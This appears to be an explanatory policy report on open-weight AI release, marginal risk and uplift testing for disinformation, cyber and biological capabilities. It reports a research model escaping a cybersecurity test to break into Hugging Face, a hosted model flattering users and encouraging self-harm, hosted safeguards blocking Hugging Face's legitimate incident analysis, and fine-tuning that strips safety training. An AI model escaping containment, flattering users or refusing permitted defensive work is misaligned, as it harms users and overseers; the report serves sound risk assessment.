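# Which AI capabilities should not be freely available: personalised disinformation, vulnerability discovery and help with dangerous synthesis

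## What it means for a capability to be freely available

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and some of their abilities are as useful to people who mean harm as to anyone else. Three abilities cause particular worry: writing disinformation fitted to a single reader, finding and exploiting flaws in software, and helping someone make a dangerous biological or chemical agent. The danger each poses depends partly on who can use it and whether anyone can stop them. A capability is freely available when anyone can use it without the permission, or even the knowledge, of the company that built the model. In practice, that happens when a company publishes the model's weights.

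### Weights and degrees of access

Weights are the numbers inside a model that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A developer sets them through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training for the leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, known as fine-tuning.

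An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model runs only on its provider's systems, and users send it requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. Most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data or training code, although people often call open-weight models "open source".

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Four matter most for misuse. Under internal use, only the developer's staff can run the model. Under vetted hosted access, the developer runs it for people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. Under public hosted access, anyone with an account can use it. If the weights are published, anyone can use it without an account.

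A single model can sit on two of these levels at once. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. (Anthropic had kept the earlier Mythos Preview from general release, partly because of its skill at writing exploits, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, recount.)

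A model can also move from one level to the next. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) hold up the Chinese developer Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more users got hosted access, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Unlike the earlier steps, publishing the weights can't be undone, while a company that only hosts a model can still publish its weights later.

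Limiting model downloads to researchers restricts access less than it seems to. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that such limits are difficult to enforce or verify, and cite Meta's first LLaMA model, in March 2023, as an example. Once enough people have the files, the weights are effectively public.

### What a provider gives up by publishing

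Suppose a person asks a hosted model for help with a crime. A separate program, called a filter, may block the request before the model receives it. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to. A second filter may block the answer before it reaches the person. The provider can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests and close the account. If these safeguards prove too weak, the provider can change them or take the model offline.

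A developer who publishes a model's weights may supply filters with them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that disabling the filters is trivial for a user who runs the model independently.

Training puts refusals into a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusals too, but further training can remove them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and note that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken it by accident. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026).

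Someone who misuses a model need not remove its safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who use models and tools as they are, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. Once one capable team has removed the safeguards and put the altered model online, ordinary users can download it. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

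The developer also cannot monitor requests when someone runs a model on a personal computer or a rented cloud server. Kapoor and colleagues allow for a partial exception, because some companies specialise in running open-weight models for customers, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. However, a misuser can avoid those companies. Without monitoring or accounts, the developer cannot ban anyone, and its rules on acceptable use remain only as licence terms, which a malicious user can ignore.

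Finally, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall or repair the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Governments also have more control over hosted models. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions in passing that Anthropic has had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. Once weights are published, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete only their own copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such deletion as a significant barrier for casual misusers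 but a weak one for motivated people, who can find the files elsewhere.

Hosted models are not secure either. Users get past their refusals with carefully worded prompts, and some providers sell fine-tuning services that customers can use to override the guardrails. Thieves might also steal a hosted model's weights, although according to the same report there were no known confirmed public cases as of December 2025. The main advantage of hosting is that the provider can correct safeguards that prove too strict or too loose. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively, accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said it would refine them. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A developer that publishes weights has to get the safeguards right the first time, and users can remove them anyway.

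### The three capabilities

Personalised disinformation is false or misleading material tailored to what is known about one reader's beliefs, fears or circumstances. A model can write a different version for every reader, which a human writer could not do for many people.

Vulnerability discovery means finding software flaws that an attacker could use. It usually comes up together with writing exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to break into a system, steal data or shut something down.

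Help with dangerous synthesis is advice that brings a person closer to making a biological or chemical agent that can injure or kill. Biological agents include toxins and pathogens such as viruses and bacteria. The help might be an explanation, a plan, or a diagnosis of why an attempt failed.

All three capabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A clinic may want to adapt its advice to each patient's worries. Software companies have to find flaws in their products before they can fix them, and vaccine research draws on much of the same biology as weapons work. A developer therefore can't remove a subject from a model without losing legitimate uses, and a filter that checks only one request often can't tell legitimate users from harmful ones.

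A fourth danger, loss of control, gets at least as much public attention. In this scenario, an AI system comes to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Publication is less obviously relevant to this danger. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release does, but they would add it if such evidence appeared.

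Restricting access to a tool can stop a person who wants to cause harm but lacks the means, but it may not stop a model from causing harm on its own. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion primarily to a research model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. OpenAI used that model only internally, which is the most restricted level of access, so a rule against publishing weights would have made no difference.

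### A capability is not the same thing as a model

A capability is a task that a model can perform, together with how well it performs it under given conditions. Developers release whole models, and one general model usually has all three capabilities to some degree, along with thousands of harmless ones. A company that hosts a model can separate these capabilities to some extent, as Anthropic does when it sells the same model with and without certain safeguards, but a company that publishes the weights releases all of them, including any that its safeguards had suppressed.

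A model may have capabilities that its developer did not expect. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its skill with software flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, which every developer of a general model wants to improve. Developers therefore have to test for a capability before ruling it out, even if they never planned to create it.

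The test also has to cover more than the model as released. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that much of the danger lies in the surrounding software, which can give a model access to files or let it run code. Users of open weights can add such software and also fine-tune the model. Tse and colleagues would therefore judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced user could get it to do, and would set a lower threshold for calling a capability dangerous than they would for a hosted model.

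### What open weights are good for

The case for publishing model weights is strong enough that even documents about the dangers include it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of misuse that nobody can monitor, but also credits open-weight models with decentralising power and enabling safety research. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described similar benefits in a 2024 report and added that users can keep their data away from third parties. This matters in medicine and finance, where sending records to an outside company may be illegal or unwise.

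Researchers need weights for much of the work on how models function internally, because a programming interface does not show them enough. They also need models to remain available, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. They add that weights alone are not enough for some studies, such as tracing a model's biases back to its training data.

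Developers can also adapt an existing open-weight model to a minority language or a specialised job at a fraction of the cost of training one, and competition from such models limits what the largest companies can charge. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a more political objection with Hall, questioning whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems.

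The hardest benefit to replace is defensive work by people whom no company would vet, or vet in time. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any of the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face's business depends on shared models, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful, but it also wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. A vetted account might have prevented the blocking, but it would not have met the need to keep the data in-house. Other defenders would struggle to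 get such an account. Foerster says that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attack find it much harder to get.

Most of these benefits do not depend on the dangerous capability. A hospital that wants private note-taking would lose little if the published model were bad at writing exploits. Cyber defence is the exception, because defenders and attackers need the same skill. Julie Merz, a researcher at Anthropic, expects attackers to gain more from it than defenders. Defense One (2026) quotes Merz predicting that within a year criminals will be hitting rural hospitals and city councils everywhere at once with ransomware. Anthropic sells hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but its chief executive opposes an outright ban on open weights and asks for mandatory safety testing of all models.

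### Why the non-expert matters most

A non-expert is a person without professional training in the relevant field. Trained virologists and professional hackers could do serious harm without a model, and they refrain mostly because they do not want to. Many more people lack the training, and a few of them do want to cause harm. If a model supplies the missing skill, far more people could become able to carry out an attack, even if the attack is not new. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

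The reasoning applies less well to disinformation, because almost anybody can write a lie. But an amateur lacks the labour to write a separate one for each of 100,000 readers.

Another practical objection is that the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and technical skill to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore think that the risk from frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is probably true of altering a model, but less so of using one, because others can share altered copies, cloud companies rent out computing power, and some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

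### The order of the decision

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found that developers and governments have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. Because publication is irreversible, they have to make the decision before release, in steps that each depend on the one before. The first step is to describe the threat: who would do what to whom, and what that person could already do with existing tools. They need that baseline to measure how much the model adds for a non-expert. They then need to weigh the evidence for each capability separately, because a result about software flaws is of little use in judging laboratory work, before comparing the three capabilities.

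A developer inclined to withhold something must also ask how long doing so would delay access, since others may soon publish an equivalent. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. The last step is to choose a restriction. The developer can try to remove the capability before publishing the weights, or keep the model hosted and vet its users. Governments can regulate release or put controls elsewhere, such as at the companies that make DNA to order.

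## Describing the threat and choosing what to compare against

A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond the baseline, which is what people could already do with existing tools. "Marginal" here means additional, so a marginal risk can be large. Absolute risk is the total harm that all available tools allow. Developers and researchers mostly argue about marginal risk, partly because it is easier to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are so rare that nobody has good figures for their absolute probability, but that comparisons can still be meaningful.

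### The marginal risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues based their six-step framework for marginal risk on threat modelling, which computer security teams use to plan defences. One of their test cases was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search for flaws, as it stood in February 2024.

1. Identify the threat: the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. In this case, individual hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers use a model to find flaws in software.
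2. Describe the existing risk without open-weight models. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program masses of odd inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits for testing break-ins.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, layer their protections so that one flaw is not enough, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open-weight model. They also doubted that the provider of a hosted model would reliably spot such misuse, since looking for flaws is often legitimate.
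5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new. Models can extend fuzzing tools and watch running systems for signs of an attack.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps led them to the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and little could be done about copies already in circulation.

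The cybersecurity result is out of date at the sixth step. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. That level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anyone repeating the analysis now would have to start from different evidence and could not assume that the old balance still holds.

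Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to check seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. The studies of disinformation, cybersecurity, biosecurity and spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to the recipient) all lacked the fourth step, evidence of added risk. The biosecurity study had shown that language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the public internet. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But on its own, it can't show whether open-weight models make society less safe. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with a baseline.

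The framework was not meant to settle a release decision by itself. It has no way of weighing risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### A formula for added harm

Suppose that N people would attempt some attack whether or not a new model existed. Each has a probability p₀ of succeeding with baseline tools, and each success causes an amount of harm H. The expected harm is then N × p₀ × H. Now suppose that the model raises the probability to p₁ and also encourages M more people to try, perhaps because the attack now looks feasible. The expected harm becomes (N + M) × p₁ × H. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives

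added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H + M × p₁ × H

The first term covers people who would have tried anyway, and the second covers attempts that the model itself encourages. The formula treats every success as equally harmful, so it underestimates the added harm if the model also makes successful attacks worse.

Risk modellers follow much the same order. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each quantity for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how the models change it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for specific scenarios, such as a criminal group breaking into a small company through a flaw in a public-facing application and demanding a ransom.

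If 1,000 people would attempt an attack anyway, a model that raises their success rate from 1% to 2% adds 10 successful attacks, and so does one that raises it from 20% to 21%. The two rises are equal as differences, at one percentage point each, but not as ratios, because the first doubles the number of successes and the second increases it by a twentieth.

The difference, rather than the ratio, is the right measure for estimating harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same 5% rise causes far more deaths when it applies to heart attacks than when it applies to shark attacks. A ratio can mislead badly without its starting point. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites a trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with internet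 search alone. That could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%.

The ratio matters when someone applies a result to people who start from a different baseline. If a model doubles a person's chances, a group that starts at 20% will reach 40%, but if it adds one percentage point, the same group will reach only 21%. A trial on one group can't show which is true. Ratios also matter for defenders with limited capacity, since an emergency team set up for 10 incidents a year will struggle with 20, while a team that handles 200 will barely notice 210.

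The two rises stop being equal once the model attracts new attackers. If 500 more people try, they add 10 successes at a success rate of 2% and 105 at 21%. The level of p₁ therefore matters as well as the change in it, and a study that measures only how much a model improves people's performance will miss the second term.

### Which actor

An untrained individual, a trained individual and a funded group need different things from a model. There are many untrained people, but their chance of success without a model is close to zero and may stay there with one, because advice is little use to someone who cannot carry it out. A trained individual, such as a science graduate, starts with a better chance and can do more with the same answer. Funded groups are few and already capable, but they could do the most harm if they succeed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's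 voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. A model would add little by explaining the basics to such a team, but it would add a great deal if it could replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred.

Words such as "novice" and "well-resourced" are vague. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The research organisation RAND similarly sorts people who might steal model weights into five tiers. The second tier includes a single person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000. A fair test depends on these details. An attacker with a few weeks can ask a model the same question a hundred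 times and keep the best answer, so a test that allows five tries will underestimate the risk.

### Which step is the bottleneck

Most attacks have several steps, and the attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of making a workable plan, then a 50% chance of getting the materials, then a 5% chance of producing something that works. Multiplied together, these give an overall chance of 2%. An AI model that made a workable plan certain would raise the overall chance only to 2.5%. If it instead raised the chance of success at the last step from 5% to 25%, the overall chance would be 10%.

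A model can therefore do very well on a test and add little risk, if the test covers a step that was already easy. The finding about pathogen information had this problem. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that it may be better to intervene later in the process. Similarly, a propagandist with 100,000 tailored messages still has to get them in front of 100,000 people. The bottleneck also depends on the actor, because a beginner needs help with nearly everything, while a skilled hacker may only be short of time.

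### Which baseline

The same model can appear to pose a serious risk or a negligible one, depending on the baseline chosen for comparison. In the invented example below, a new open-weight model gives a non-expert a 10% chance of completing a harmful task.

| Baseline | Success at baseline | Success with the new model | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 2% | 10% | 80 |
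| Hosted models with safeguards | 5% | 10% | 50 |
| Existing open-weight models | 9% | 10% | 10 |

The first row estimates how much language models as a whole, including this one, have added, while the last row estimates what this one release would change. A developer who reported only the last row could therefore fairly call the release harmless, and a critic who reported only the first could fairly call it dangerous.

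Real assessments vary in the same way. Williams and colleagues list comparisons with human performance, an earlier year's models, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes modern AI. A single company can use both kinds of baseline, as OpenAI does. It defines its threshold for biological help against the tools of 2021. But when it decided whether to publish gpt-oss, it gave particular weight to the comparison with models already available, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after release (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

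Hosted models are an awkward baseline for an open-weight release because a provider can later tighten their safeguards or withdraw them. The open-weight model then adds more risk than it did at release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also rejects judging each open-weight release against the developer's previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope".

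### How developers word their thresholds

Many large developers have published frameworks that set capability thresholds for adding safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, the lower threshold usually concerns help to non-experts.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they would not otherwise have had, in creating known threats. The framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, where the damage could be catastrophic. Both definitions describe someone with some technical training. In Zhang's survey of twelve developers' policies,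 Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors" and Meta to "low and moderate skill actors". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker.

OpenAI's baseline is "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021. Anthropic gives a date, 2023, only for its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Neither company says how many people the model must help. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the "High" level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed in the first case and all 10,000 in the second.

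The wording for cyberattacks is less about non-experts. OpenAI's "High" level is a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", whoever uses it, and Anthropic's list of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks. Neither company has a threshold for personalised disinformation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that such frameworks typically cover a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and harm on that scale could rarely be traced to a disinformation campaign.

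Open-weight developers have mostly published less. Zhang found that companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not disclosed which attackers they worry about, although they have the least control after release. (Z.AI's framework came out after that survey.)

### Many small additions

Suppose every developer follows the same rule and publishes a model only if it raises the success rate by no more than one percentage point over existing open-weight models. If the rate starts at 2% with web search alone, ten releases could raise it to 12% without anyone breaking the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that shifting baselines can hide the increase.

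*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more bluntly that a developer whose next model would add too much risk can reach the same point in smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. It compares marginal-risk reasoning to a laboratory excusing its poor security because another laboratory's is just as bad. Williams and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They accept that marginal tests have a place in other industries. European transport rules, for instance, use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, but that baseline is not supposed to get worse.

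The ten-company calculation overstates the danger in one respect. It adds up the contributions of similar releases, but someone who already has a capable model gains little from a second one like it. Defenders of marginal analysis go further and say that withholding a model achieves nothing when an equivalent is already public. Williams and colleagues answer that, for misuse, this holds only if the attacker knows that the other model exists and what it can do, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using the two together. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

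Some developers have written the argument from competition into their policies. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the rival. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. When absolute risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies on a marginal argument to proceed, its policy now requires it to publish the comparison with competitors and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, its board and an oversight trust must also approve the decision. These conditions make the reasoning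 visible but don't limit the total risk.

Tse and colleagues would base the scrutiny of an open-weight release on how it compares with the best hosted models, with the most intensive testing for one that surpasses them and a lighter process for one well below. This spares small developers a great deal of work. But the best models keep improving, so a model well below them may still be more dangerous than anything that existed a few years earlier.

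Another reply is that absolute risk depends on defences as well as models. If banks block fraudulent payments, software companies fix flaws faster and suppliers check who is ordering dangerous materials, the same capability does less damage. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* calls risk management "a shared task" and warns against treating restrictions on models as the main protection. This is partly right, but a developer has to count the defences that exist on the day of release. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* accepts that better screening of DNA orders would reduce the danger from models that can help make biological weapons. It still expects a high number of deaths from publishing them now, because those defences are not in place.

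The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends fixing a tolerable level of risk first and judging marginal increases against it. In principle, this would stop risk from gradually rising with each release. But if earlier releases have already brought risk to the limit, the next developer would have to withhold a model that adds very little, while the models that raised the risk stay in circulation. A developer therefore needs to compare a new model with current tools, to see what withholding it can still prevent, and with a fixed baseline year, to see how far the total risk has risen. If the model adds little risk but the total is unacceptable, withholding it will not bring the total down. That would require stronger defences or limits that bind every developer.

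## Measuring how much a model helps a non-expert

The formula for added harm uses the success rate with baseline tools, p₀, and the success rate with the new model, p₁. The difference, p₁ − p₀, is the model's uplift. Researchers can't measure either rate directly without letting people attempt real attacks, so they set harmless tasks that resemble part of an attack. The easiest method is to ask the model questions. The most demanding methods involve weeks of laboratory work by volunteers, or retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible.

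### Question tests

A question test, or benchmark, compares a model's answers with those of experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about laboratory problems, and experts average 22%. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models.

These tests measure how much knowledge a model contains, but not whether a beginner could get that knowledge out of it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. A written test also can't measure manual skill.

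A low score used to be more conclusive than a high one, because a model that knows much less than an expert is unlikely to turn a novice into one. Developers could therefore stop testing after a low score. Models now outscore experts on most biology tests, so those tests no longer provide that reassurance. Harder tests may restore it for a while. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 new tasks in November 2026. OpenAI argues that older tests rely on images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of raw results. But METR observes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months.

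Question tests still make sense as a first check on every model because rerunning one costs little, though writing one is expensive. METR estimates that the virology test cost $0.4 million to write and that LAB-Bench, a set of more than 2,400 questions on biological research, cost $2.9 million.

### Trials at a computer

In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants the model and others only the baseline tools, then compare how well the two groups do. If they assign participants to the groups at random, differences in talent and motivation should roughly even out.

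The fourfold rise in novices' accuracy on biosecurity tasks came from a trial of this kind. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 novices to work on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between tasks with models and tasks without them, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with models or without them.

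This kind of trial suits threats where the main obstacle is planning, design or troubleshooting, but it can't show whether participants could carry out the plan. Motivation is another weakness. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in the written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. That gave them little reason to cheat, but also less reason to persist than someone intent on an attack would have.

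### Trials in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran the largest hands-on trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet and the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other group had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

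The trial measured practical success, which the other methods can only suggest. But unlike in a real project, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process.

A laboratory trial is worth running when a model already does well on question tests and the remaining doubt is about physical work. This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR, one of whose researchers helped run it, thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. It also warns that other threats will be harder to study. For example, a trial of expert teams working on new weapons would need participants who are difficult to recruit and a way to measure success in research that nobody has done before.

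### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without a model, and researchers want to know whether the model raises that to 10%. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). A standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

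Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, 7.5%, and the constants 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The two products in the brackets come to 0.730 and 0.312. Squaring their sum gives 1.086, and dividing by 0.05² gives a little over 434. The trial therefore needs 435 people per group, or 870 in all. Detecting a smaller rise, from 5% to 7.5%, would need about 1,470 per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the original trial's size from 435 to about 740 per group.

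Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 participants per group because they expected a much larger effect, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group completing the three core tasks. Only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the model group did, a difference well within chance. The data fit anything from the model group doing about 10 percentage points worse to its doing about 7 points better, so the increase of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for is very unlikely. The null result does not rule out a smaller benefit, such as a rise from 5% to 10%, which would mean 50 more successes per 1,000 attempts. The team calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

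Researchers can get more from a small trial by recording how far each participant got, not only who finished, as Hong and colleagues did. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis tests and instead describe in detail how the AI changes what people do, on the grounds that nobody currently uses these studies for a "go/no-go" decision. But publishing weights is such a decision, and a developer can't learn from a description whether the AI raises the success rate by one percentage point or ten.

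### Cyber ranges

An attack on software happens entirely on computers, so testers can let the model attempt one alone. The simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to navigate without guidance, combining several weaknesses.

Neither isolated puzzles nor cyber ranges measure uplift, because no novice takes part. They still matter for non-experts because someone whose model can run a whole attack needs little skill of their own. A range is the better test of automation, since a model may solve isolated puzzles and still fail to navigate a network. Wallace and colleagues treat failure on a range as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own. They are more cautious about what success shows, because their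 ranges were simpler than a real company's systems.

### Malicious fine-tuning: the gpt-oss study

Users can change an open-weight model after release, so Tse and colleagues regard ordinary test scores as only a lower bound on the worst it could do. They call malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before release. In malicious fine-tuning, the developer trains its own model to be as harmful as possible and then tests the result.

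OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, whereas other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They took a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

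They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, until it hardly ever refused. To make it better at biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it biology questions, including laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a browser and common security tools. The table compares the fine-tuned models with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields, and with open-weight models of the time.

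| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Explaining failures in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
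| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Five cyber ranges | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

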